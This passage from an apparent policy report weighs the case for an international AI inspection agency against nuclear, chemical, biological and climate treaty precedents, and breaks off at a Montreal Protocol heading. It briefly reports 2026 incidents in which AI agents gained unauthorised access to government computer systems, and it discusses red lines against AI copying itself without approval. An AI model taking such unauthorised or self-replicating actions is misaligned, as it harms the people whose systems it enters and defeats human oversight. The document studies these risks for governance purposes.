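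The members' wording of the superintelligence threshold is too vague for anyone to say whether AI has crossed it. Governments could replace it with a specific test, such as whether AI agents can carry an open-ended research project from the first idea to a paper that outside experts accept. The experts would need access to unreleased models, because a developer might use its strongest system internally for months before selling it, or never sell it.

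Errors in either direction could do serious harm. A false alarm might lead governments to restrict systems that are making discoveries in mathematics and medicine, and would make the next warning harder to believe. If governments missed a real danger, one company or country could gain a lead so large that the others could no longer punish it for breaking an agreement.

### What "more concentrated" could mean

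The advisory body made "more concentrated" risks a condition for considering an agency. It probably meant that the danger would come from only a few developers, because elsewhere in the United Nations report the members mostly used the word in this sense, for example when they worried about power in the hands of "a handful of technology companies".

It may also have meant that the danger would consist of a few kinds of harm. Just after stating the condition, the members listed precedents that each concerned a narrow set of activities, such as chemical weapons and human cloning. In 1975, for instance, scientists limited gene-splicing experiments. They required stricter containment for experiments with a higher estimated risk, and in effect ruled out some high-risk experiments for which nobody could guarantee containment. These limits worked for a small class of experiments that a biologist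 could recognise.

The number of developers determines how many places inspectors must visit and how many governments must agree. The number of harms determines how precisely states can write the rules and what expertise the inspectors need.

| | Few kinds of harm | Many kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Few developers** | Clear rules and few sites; the strongest case for an agency | Few sites, but rules are hard to write; licensing whole companies may work better |
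| **Many developers** | Clear rules, but too many sites; protecting likely targets may work better | The weakest case for an agency; mostly a matter for national law |

The condition on developers is arguably true for now. The most serious incidents of 2026 involved models from two companies, and few others can build systems as capable. This may change soon. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and each new downloadable model adds users whom no inspector could visit. The two companies may also dominate the list of incidents partly because they searched their records or outsiders examined them.

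Nearly all the incidents involved unauthorised access or other unwanted actions on computer systems, but they don't show how common other harms are, because staff switched off safeguards and watched most closely in hacking tests. A general-purpose model could also help with fraud, weapons or surveillance. An agency that dealt only with hacking would have a clear job but would leave most of these dangers to others.

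### The call for red lines

Some campaigners think states should agree on prohibitions and enforcement without waiting for risk to reach any threshold. On 22 September 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. CeSIA and two other nonprofits organised it, and more than 200 prominent people signed it at its launch, including ten Nobel laureates and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories asked governments to agree on clear, verifiable red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement and an independent organisation to carry it out.

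A red line can be easier to judge than the advisory body's thresholds, because it concerns an act. Inspectors can check whether a developer let an AI system copy itself without human approval, but "signs of superintelligence" is too vague to check. The campaigners suggested red lines ranging from autonomous replication and the design of biological weapons to mass surveillance and AI that pretends to be a person, but they did not settle on a list. Inspectors might look for the first two at a frontier developer. To look for mass surveillance, they would have to investigate governments, including some whose votes would be needed to create the agency.

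The United States responded within days, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the country totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaigners' deadline, states had not agreed on any worldwide red lines or created an organisation to enforce them.

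Narrower limits also exist, and some predate the call. The European Union bans certain uses of AI, and the United States and China have agreed not to leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI. Red lines also became an issue in the United States in 2026, when the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to remove contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Employees of Google and OpenAI called for limits on military AI, and Senator Adam Schiff proposed writing Anthropic's limits into law. The dispute showed that a government can press one of its own companies to drop a red line, and that same government would have to consent to any international one.

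### The case for resilience

Kapoor and colleagues read the same evidence differently. They think advanced AI will transform society, but that the pace of this change will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations adapt than by how quickly the technology improves. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued against treating it as a potentially superintelligent species.

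They favour a broad set of defences, of which making models behave as intended is only one. They think resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected defence, and they want it to become central. They also want serious reform of the institutions that organise knowledge, work and government. They think some of the AI industry's strongest critics and many of its chief executives wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Because of this assumption, those critics concentrate on slowing the technology down.

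Under the earlier formula, this view raises the probability of danger needed to justify an agency. If capable models are widely available, inspections at a few companies prevent less of the harm, so e is smaller. If hospitals and banks can recover quickly from an attack, L is smaller too. Halving both would raise that threshold in the first example from 5 to 20 per cent. Resilience also helps against ordinary criminals and software faults, so spending on it is worthwhile even if fears about uncontrollable AI prove wrong.

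The 2026 incidents partly support them. AISI could repair its test environment, and Anthropic found little real-world damage in its October cases. Better defences at the affected agencies might have stopped some of the intrusions whatever the models were trying to do.

The argument from slow human change is weaker for harms that do not depend on anyone adopting AI. A hospital may take years to introduce an AI system, but an agent can break into its records without its cooperation. Resilience is also far from complete. OpenAI's agents got into government systems in two rich countries, and poorer countries have far fewer people to respond. Kapoor and colleagues want dramatic institutional change, which will also be slow.

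They do not dismiss the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models, partly for early warning of what such automation might do. If agents began to pass those tests, and the strongest models stayed inside a few companies, two of their reasons for doubting the value of an inspectorate would be much weaker.

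## Nuclear and chemical weapons inspection as precedents

The United Nations advisory body based its argument partly on history, writing that "there is precedent for such evolution". Its main examples were chemical weapons and nuclear energy. States began restricting chemical weapons through promises alone in 1899, and put them under international inspection only in the 1990s. In both fields governments strengthened institutions over time, but usually after a shock and seldom just because the danger had been rising. They also gave inspectors much more power to investigate than to punish.

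### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, seven months after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a US committee under Dean Acheson and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal proposed an international agency to control atomic energy. It was both the first and the most powerful nuclear agency that governments have seriously discussed.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear programmes. A country needs much the same mines, reactors and fuel plants for electricity as for bombs, so inspectors would often have had to guess what a government intended. Able scientists were also unlikely to want a job that was only policing. The report therefore proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself, leaving countries to do the safer work under licence. Inspectors could then treat any national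 enrichment plant as a breach, without having to prove what it was for.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift penalties for countries that broke the rules, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned before controls were set up, and it refused to give up its veto. It declined to endorse the plan in December 1946 and tested its own bomb in 1949.

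Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which try to explain this failure. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blamed the emerging Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

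The order of the steps gave the Soviet Union enough reason to refuse. It would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. Removing the veto made the offer worse for Moscow, because Western countries and their allies had most of the votes at the UN and the Soviet Union was the country most likely to be punished. Both governments knew how dangerous the bomb was, but they disagreed about which of them the offer would leave stronger.

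### From a small agency to full safeguards

States founded the IAEA in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed such an agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. By then the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, far more powerful than the atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The new agency was much weaker than the one Baruch had proposed. It did not own the world's uranium, and permanent members of the UN Security Council could still veto enforcement.

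The International Atomic Energy Agency offered countries help using nuclear technology for power, medicine and agriculture in return for a promise not to use that help for weapons. At first, inspectors checked only the plants and materials that a country had agreed to put under safeguards, so a government could legally run an uninspected reactor next to an inspected one. Eisenhower had also wanted the agency to hold a common stock of nuclear fuel, but this never worked as planned because countries preferred to buy from one another.

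France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. Between those tests, the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons, and promised in return to negotiate on disarmament in good faith.

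Hatz reports that, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The treaty also required less of them than the Baruch Plan had, with most inspections to take place in other countries.

Under full safeguards, a government declares all its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare it with the plant's records, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it between visits. The more quickly a country could turn a material into a bomb, the more often inspectors need to visit.

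The International Atomic Energy Agency's governing board has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). No country has a veto on the board, so a majority can find even an ally of Russia or the United States in breach.

After that finding, the IAEA can withdraw technical help and suspend a member's privileges, but otherwise it can only report the country to the UN Security Council. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) stresses that enforcement therefore often depends on what individual governments, especially the superpowers, want.

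### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the NPT and accepted full safeguards. Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and let inspectors go anywhere. The inspectors then discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had never entered.

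IAEA inspectors routinely checked that a country's declaration was correct, but they had little means of finding out whether it was complete. In 1992 the agency's board confirmed that it could ask for "special inspections" at undeclared sites. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries can add to their safeguards. A country with a protocol in force has to declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can take environmental samples and can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there.

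The Additional Protocol addressed the specific weakness that Iraq had exposed, but it took six years. It is also optional, so a government with something to hide can decline it. More than 140 countries have brought it into force. North Korea never did, and Iran applied it for two periods without ratifying it, then stopped in 2021.

Iraq is also the clearest case of good inspection being ignored. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later and found no such programme either.

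### North Korea after a finding of breach

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors start work until 1992. Within months, the inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board found it in breach in April and reported it to the Security Council, which only called on it to cooperate.

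A 1994 deal with the United States did more, freezing North Korea's plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test, more than 13 years after the board's finding.

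Inspectors returned in 2007, and North Korea expelled them again in 2009. Since then the IAEA has relied on satellite images and public information. On 18 November 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that North Korea was extending its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Builders had started the extension in mid-September and finished the outside by late October, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The agency can date a new building to within weeks from satellite images, but it cannot tell from them how much enriched uranium the plant produces.

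Enforcement has become weaker as the arsenal has grown. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

### Iran up to late 2026

Iran's case began more promisingly. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites, and IAEA inspections confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The permanent members were willing to act together, so the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. Wasil and colleagues link these sanctions to the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief.

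The Iran nuclear deal began to fail when the United States, which was not under inspection, left in 2018. The US government argued that the terms were too weak, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was keeping them. As American sanctions tightened, Iran started exceeding the deal's limits.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way around the Security Council veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the procedure worked less well in practice than intended.

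By then Iran had shut inspectors out of its most important sites. The board had formally found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), and the United States joined the attack later that month. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. A second war broke out on 28 February 2026.

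On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight countries abstaining. Russia and China said the decision had no legal basis. The Council discussed the matter on 27 October (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Russia and China had been unable to stop the board from making its finding, but either could veto new sanctions in the Council, so observers regarded the referral as largely symbolic.

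The inspectors' knowledge is now out of date. When they last had access, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. Grossi has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but the agency has not verified it for about a year and a half. The agency also does not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). In the last quarter, inspectors inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

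Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. Its foreign ministry denies any breach and blames the dispute on the American and Israeli strikes (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". In a joint statement, they say there is no technical obstacle to inspections (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iranian members of parliament have debated leaving the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

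The finding of June 2025 came a day before the strikes and followed a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, so the strikes did not cause it. The strikes do account for much of what happened afterwards, because inspectors had been visiting Iran's declared enrichment plants until the war began. The bombs destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running, but they also stopped inspectors from keeping count of the uranium.

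Other governments will have noticed this. Whether or not the attackers learned anything from the IAEA, a country that declares its most valuable sites to an international agency also identifies them to its enemies. Governments would have the same worry about declaring their largest data centres.

### Chemical weapons

Poison gas killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and in 1925 states banned its use in war through the Geneva Protocol. They could still make and store it, many reserved the right to use it in retaliation, and nobody checked whether they complied. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s and against its own Kurdish population, killing thousands in the town of Halabja in 1988.

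Governments finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and it took effect in 1997. Iraq's chemical attacks had made the old ban on use look worthless, and the end of the Cold War had made the superpowers' stockpiles seem less useful. The convention bans possession as well as use. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), watches members destroy their weapons and makes routine visits to commercial chemical plants. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

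The OPCW has one power that the IAEA lacks, the "challenge inspection". Any member can demand an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and the target cannot refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no government asked for one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accuser whose inspectors find nothing will look foolish and may soon face a demand in return.

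Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened to respond with force. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. But Syria had not declared everything, and chemical attacks continued. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW inquiry to identify those responsible. The inquiry blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed its renewal.

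The other members worked around the veto. In 2018 they voted to let the OPCW's own staff identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote. They could not go much further without the Security Council, where Russia protected its ally. These penalties did not persuade the Syrian government to invite inspectors in, but its successors did so after rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

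In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. According to Wasil and colleagues, the OPCW did not open a formal investigation, because it considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated". Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in an ordinary election before the US determination.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, but it has no inspectorate. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

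The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but violated it through its Biopreparat programme, which ran from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox, some for intercontinental missiles. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. Other governments learned the scale of the programme only from defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989.

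These discoveries did lead to talks. In 1991 states asked a group of experts to study ways of checking compliance, and a second group later negotiated a draft protocol with declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that a state that cheated could still hide its work in laboratories it did not have to declare. They also feared that visits would expose American companies' secrets. Inspections intrusive enough to find the hidden work would have put those secrets at greater risk.

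A few months later, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people, but the talks did not revive. Members still rely mostly on the annual reports that each submits about its own laboratories. Wasil and colleagues put the permanent staff supporting them at three, while the OPCW has about 500.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that the Soviet biological weapons programme went undetected under the Biological Weapons Convention because the treaty lacked verification. That is probably right, but inspectors might have missed the programme anyway, as they missed Iraq's nuclear programme, and biological work is easier to hide. The same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy its stock in an afternoon and grow it again from a few cells. AI is more like biology than nuclear energy in this respect, since anyone with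 a copy of a model can make more.

### Agreements without a global agency

Two of the case studies concern arrangements without an international inspectorate. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, inspected each other's long-range nuclear forces. START I, in force from 1994, allowed short-notice inspections. At certain missile plants, the other side's inspectors were on duty around the clock and could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned item.

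Inspections between the United States and Russia worked, with some gaps, for nearly three decades. Russia stopped inspections under the latest treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both sides said they would respect the limits on warheads, but they could no longer fully verify each other's compliance. The treaty expired in February 2026. This history shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspection by each other, but when only two countries are involved, either can end it over an unrelated dispute.

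The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate their controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology, is weaker still. It has no inspectors, each member decides how to apply the common lists, and any member can block changes to them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it obstructed updates to the lists. The other members had no procedure for expelling Russia, and some introduced controls of their own outside the arrangement.

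### Why states strengthened the rules

| Change | What came before | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (rejected) | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | International control, and punishment without a veto |
| IAEA, 1957 | Hydrogen bombs; growing interest in nuclear power | Inspection of particular plants |
| NPT, 1970 | The Cuban missile crisis; French and Chinese tests | Safeguards on all material in countries without the bomb |
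| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Iraq's hidden programme | Wider declarations and access |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Iraq's gas attacks; the end of the Cold War | A ban on possession, with inspectors |
| OPCW power to name attackers, 2018 | Attacks in Syria; a Russian veto | Findings of responsibility |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 (rejected) | Exposure of the Soviet programme | Nothing |

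The IAEA's history suggests that rising danger is not enough to produce stronger institutions. During the arms race, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew to about 70,000 by the mid-1980s, while the agency's powers hardly changed. The Additional Protocol, which expanded those powers, came after the Cold War, when the risk of a nuclear exchange between the superpowers had fallen.

A shock preceded most of the changes, but shocks also preceded both of the rejected plans, so a shock was not enough. The successful changes were also ones that the most powerful countries expected to benefit from, or at least to lose little by. The NPT let the superpowers keep their bombs. The Chemical Weapons Convention required them to give up their stockpiles, but by then they had less use for chemical weapons. The Baruch Plan would have denied the Soviet Union the chance to build a bomb, and the American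 government thought the biological protocol would expose its companies without catching cheats.

This pattern is only suggestive because there are so few cases. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that the early nuclear period is a single case, and Ord's that nobody can observe how history would have gone otherwise. We can also easily construct an explanation based on what great powers wanted once we know which treaties they signed.

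The evidence on punishment is more consistent. Only the Baruch Plan would have let an international body impose strong penalties that no great power could veto, and it failed. Every later reform that succeeded expanded what inspectors could see or report. When a finding did lead to serious penalties, as with Iran after 2006, the permanent members of the UN Security Council had agreed to them case by case.

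Inspection can still be useful when violations are not reliably punished. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. American security guarantees, the cost of a bomb and public opinion also held countries back, so inspectors deserve only part of the credit. But they gave countries that did not want a bomb some assurance that their neighbours were not building one.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

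The advisory body accepted that its nuclear comparison had limits. Making a bomb requires well-defined processes and particular materials, which are unevenly distributed and largely controlled by governments. AI is a general-purpose technology, and private companies lead its development. According to the works Hatz reviewed, software is intangible, AI changes quickly, and governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on the bomb's after Hiroshima.

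Some of these differences matter less than they first appear. Private ownership did not prevent chemical inspections, and the OPCW has made thousands of visits to commercial plants. Software is a harder problem because it is intangible, but Baker, in a 2023 study of nuclear arms control, argued that governments could make this problem manageable by checking physical inputs such as chips and preparing the methods in advance. Hickey concluded from a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles that developers should make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart, so that inspectors have something definite to look for. Acheson and Lilienthal's rule that any national enrichment plant would be a breach had the same purpose.

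AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which could make it harder for states to agree that AI is dangerous. Wasil reports the view that states needed a consensus on the nuclear danger before they could create the IAEA. In 2024, experts still disagreed about whether, when and how advanced AI would threaten global security, and the AI incidents of 2026 did too little damage to settle the disagreement. But the Baruch Plan failed within 18 months of Hiroshima, so agreement about the danger would not be enough.

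The inspection precedents are least helpful in dealing with the speed of AI development. The Additional Protocol took six years to write, but uranium enrichment changed little in that time. An AI agency could have a scientific advisory board like the one that helps keep the chemical convention's rules up to date, but that board can only advise. Hatz concedes that AI may develop so fast that the most relevant historical comparison changes before researchers finish studying it.

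Hatz's main reply to the critics is that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies are very different. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed approaches to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defence of the research, but it gives the escalation argument little support, because the advisory body used history to suggest what states may do when AI becomes more dangerous, and that prediction depends on the cases being alike.

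The biggest difference between inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and inspections of AI would be who is inspected. The NPT works largely because countries with nuclear weapons support inspections in countries without them. If AI risks become more concentrated, inspectors would need to go mainly to the United States and China. Emery-Xu and colleagues have proposed an "NPT+", under which a limited number of countries would have advanced AI, follow rules on its use and share the benefits. The leading countries would accept this more easily, but it would formally divide the world into countries with advanced AI and countries without it. Critics have long objected to a similar division in the NPT. The START treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention are closer models for inspecting powerful countries. Under both, the great powers opened their own sites because their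 rivals had to do the same.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead suggested that rival powers could deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by being ready to sabotage each other's AI projects. The Iranian case suggests that combining such threats with inspection is risky, because an attack may delay a programme but may also leave inspectors unsure what is left of it.

Wasil draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same history. He thinks it unrealistic to expect countries to comply steadily with any treaty, but argues that an AI agreement would only have to hold until researchers learn how to control very advanced systems. Nobody knows how long that would take. Wasil suggests that a joint international laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years, depending on tension between the great powers, spending on verification and enforcement, and technical breakthroughs. By comparison,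 North Korea's plutonium freeze lasted eight years, and Iran kept within the limits of the 2015 deal for about three and a half.

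## Climate and ozone treaties as precedents

Environmental treaties are a closer precedent for frontier AI than weapons treaties, which mostly restrain governments, because they have to change what private companies make and sell. The climate and ozone treaties also developed in roughly the order that the advisory body recommended for AI. Scientists assessed the danger, states signed a framework convention, and then they agreed on a protocol with specific limits. The ozone protocol has almost ended production of the chemicals it covers. The climate protocol had an enforcement branch, but the new treaty that governments agreed on 18 years after that protocol has no penalties.

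### From the climate panel to Kyoto

In 1988 two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists assess published research in reports that take years to write, and governments approve the summaries line by line. The first report came out in 1990. Two years later states signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aims to keep greenhouse gases below a dangerous level but sets no binding limits on emissions.

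The economist Scott Barrett noted in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) that by 2008 only four countries were outside the convention and compliance was perfect. He did not count this as a success, because the convention did not require its members to cut emissions.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits, but only for industrialised countries. Together they had to cut their average annual emissions for 2008 to 2012 to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. A country that emitted less than its allowance could sell the rest. The United States accepted a cut of 7 per cent in the negotiations, but the Senate had already voted unanimously against any treaty that would harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries in the same period (Sunstein, 2008). The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to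 ratify it.

### Kyoto's penalty

Kyoto's compliance committee had a branch that gave advice and another that enforced the rules. The enforcement branch had ten members with legal experience, who served in a personal capacity. If they could not agree, three-quarters of them could find a country in breach, as long as this included majorities of the members from industrialised and from developing countries. No government had a veto. UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) lists what would happen to a country that emitted more than its allowance, after counting any allowances it had bought:

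- The branch would deduct 1.3 times the excess from the country's allowance for the next period.
- The country would have three months to submit a plan for meeting its next limit, and would report on it every year.
- The branch would suspend the country's right to sell allowances until the country showed that it would meet the next limit.

Suppose a country had an allowance of 1,000 million tonnes for 2008 to 2012 and emitted 1,100 million. It would lose 130 million tonnes from its next allowance, 100 million to make up for the excess and 30 million as a penalty. In effect the country would have borrowed the extra emissions for five years at about 5.4 per cent interest a year.

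A country that owed 130 million tonnes could easily avoid repaying them, because each country had to consent to its own limit for the next period. If it expected to need 1,000 million tonnes, it could insist on an allowance of 1,130 million, and the deduction would leave it with what it needed. Barrett called this a "phantom" penalty. The country could also break the next limit and carry the debt forward again. Losing the right to sell allowances would seldom matter to a country that was already short of them. The penalty was also not legally binding, because that required an amendment to the protocol that states never adopted.

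Canada took the simpler route of leaving the Kyoto Protocol, and the enforcement branch never ruled on its emissions. It had promised to cut them to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 25 per cent above it. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the withdrawal in December 2011. According to the United Nations' notice *Canada* (2011), the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first commitment period ended.

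Kyoto had no fines, although China Daily (2011) reported that leaving saved Canada about $14 billion in penalties. In his full statement, in Maclean's *Canada out of Kyoto*, Kent described the $14 billion as money that taxpayers would have transferred to other countries, presumably to buy enough allowances to comply. He also argued that Kyoto could not work because it did not cover US or Chinese emissions. His government therefore had reasons to leave other than avoiding Kyoto's penalty, which gave it no incentive to stay.

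The enforcement branch had some effect on reporting. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading for about seven months, until Greece fixed its system for counting emissions. The countries that stayed in Kyoto also met their first limits, some by buying allowances. Many of the spare allowances came from Russia and Eastern Europe, where emissions had collapsed with the economy in the early 1990s, before the protocol was negotiated. Downs and colleagues warned against taking this sort of compliance as proof that enforcement is unnecessary.

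Barrett contrasted Kyoto's penalty with one that other countries impose. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization found that they broke its rules. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. A country that breaks a trade rule cannot negotiate its own punishment, and it would lose a great deal by leaving the organisation.

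### What governments gave up in Paris

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments gave up enforcement to gain participation. Each country writes its own pledge and must submit a new one every five years, but has no legal duty to achieve it. The agreement's compliance committee, made up of experts, must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. The committee can ask a government why it has not submitted a pledge and help it write one.

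When the United States announced its second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, only Iran, Libya and Yemen were outside it, according to VOVWORLD's *US to withdraw from climate deal on Jan. 27, 2026, says UN*. The United States had first left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. Its second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump went further and ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the climate convention and the IPCC, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). The exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026). Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin both, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Removing the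 threat of punishment was therefore not enough to keep the world's second-largest emitter in the agreement.

Emissions have grown more slowly since the Paris Agreement but have not clearly begun to fall. They came to 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of UNEP's latest annual report. They grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8 per cent a year from 2016. UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C, the more ambitious of the Paris temperature goals, unavoidable. Current pledges fall far short of the cuts needed to return warming to that level by 2100.

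| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Current pledges, if every country keeps them | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed for the lowest possible overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

*Cuts are relative to emissions in 2025.*

The pledges would lead to about 2.6°C of warming by 2100, and current policies to 2.8°C, as Borenstein reported in *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had put the figure for the pledges at 2.3 to 2.5°C. UNEP blames the increase on the American withdrawal and on revised estimates of past emissions. Among countries whose emissions rose in 2025, the United States accounted for 70 per cent of the combined increase.

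Projected warming has fallen over the longer term. According to UNEP, the policies in place when states adopted the Paris Agreement pointed to just under 4°C, and the agreement has played a pivotal role in the improvement. However, some of the improvement comes from changes in UNEP's methods, and solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Nobody can say how much of that growth would have happened without the agreement. Pledges have probably encouraged governments to adopt climate policies, but in 2025 UNEP found that the G20 economies, which produce 77 per cent of emissions, were not on track as a group to meet their pledges for 2030.

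### The Montreal Protocol

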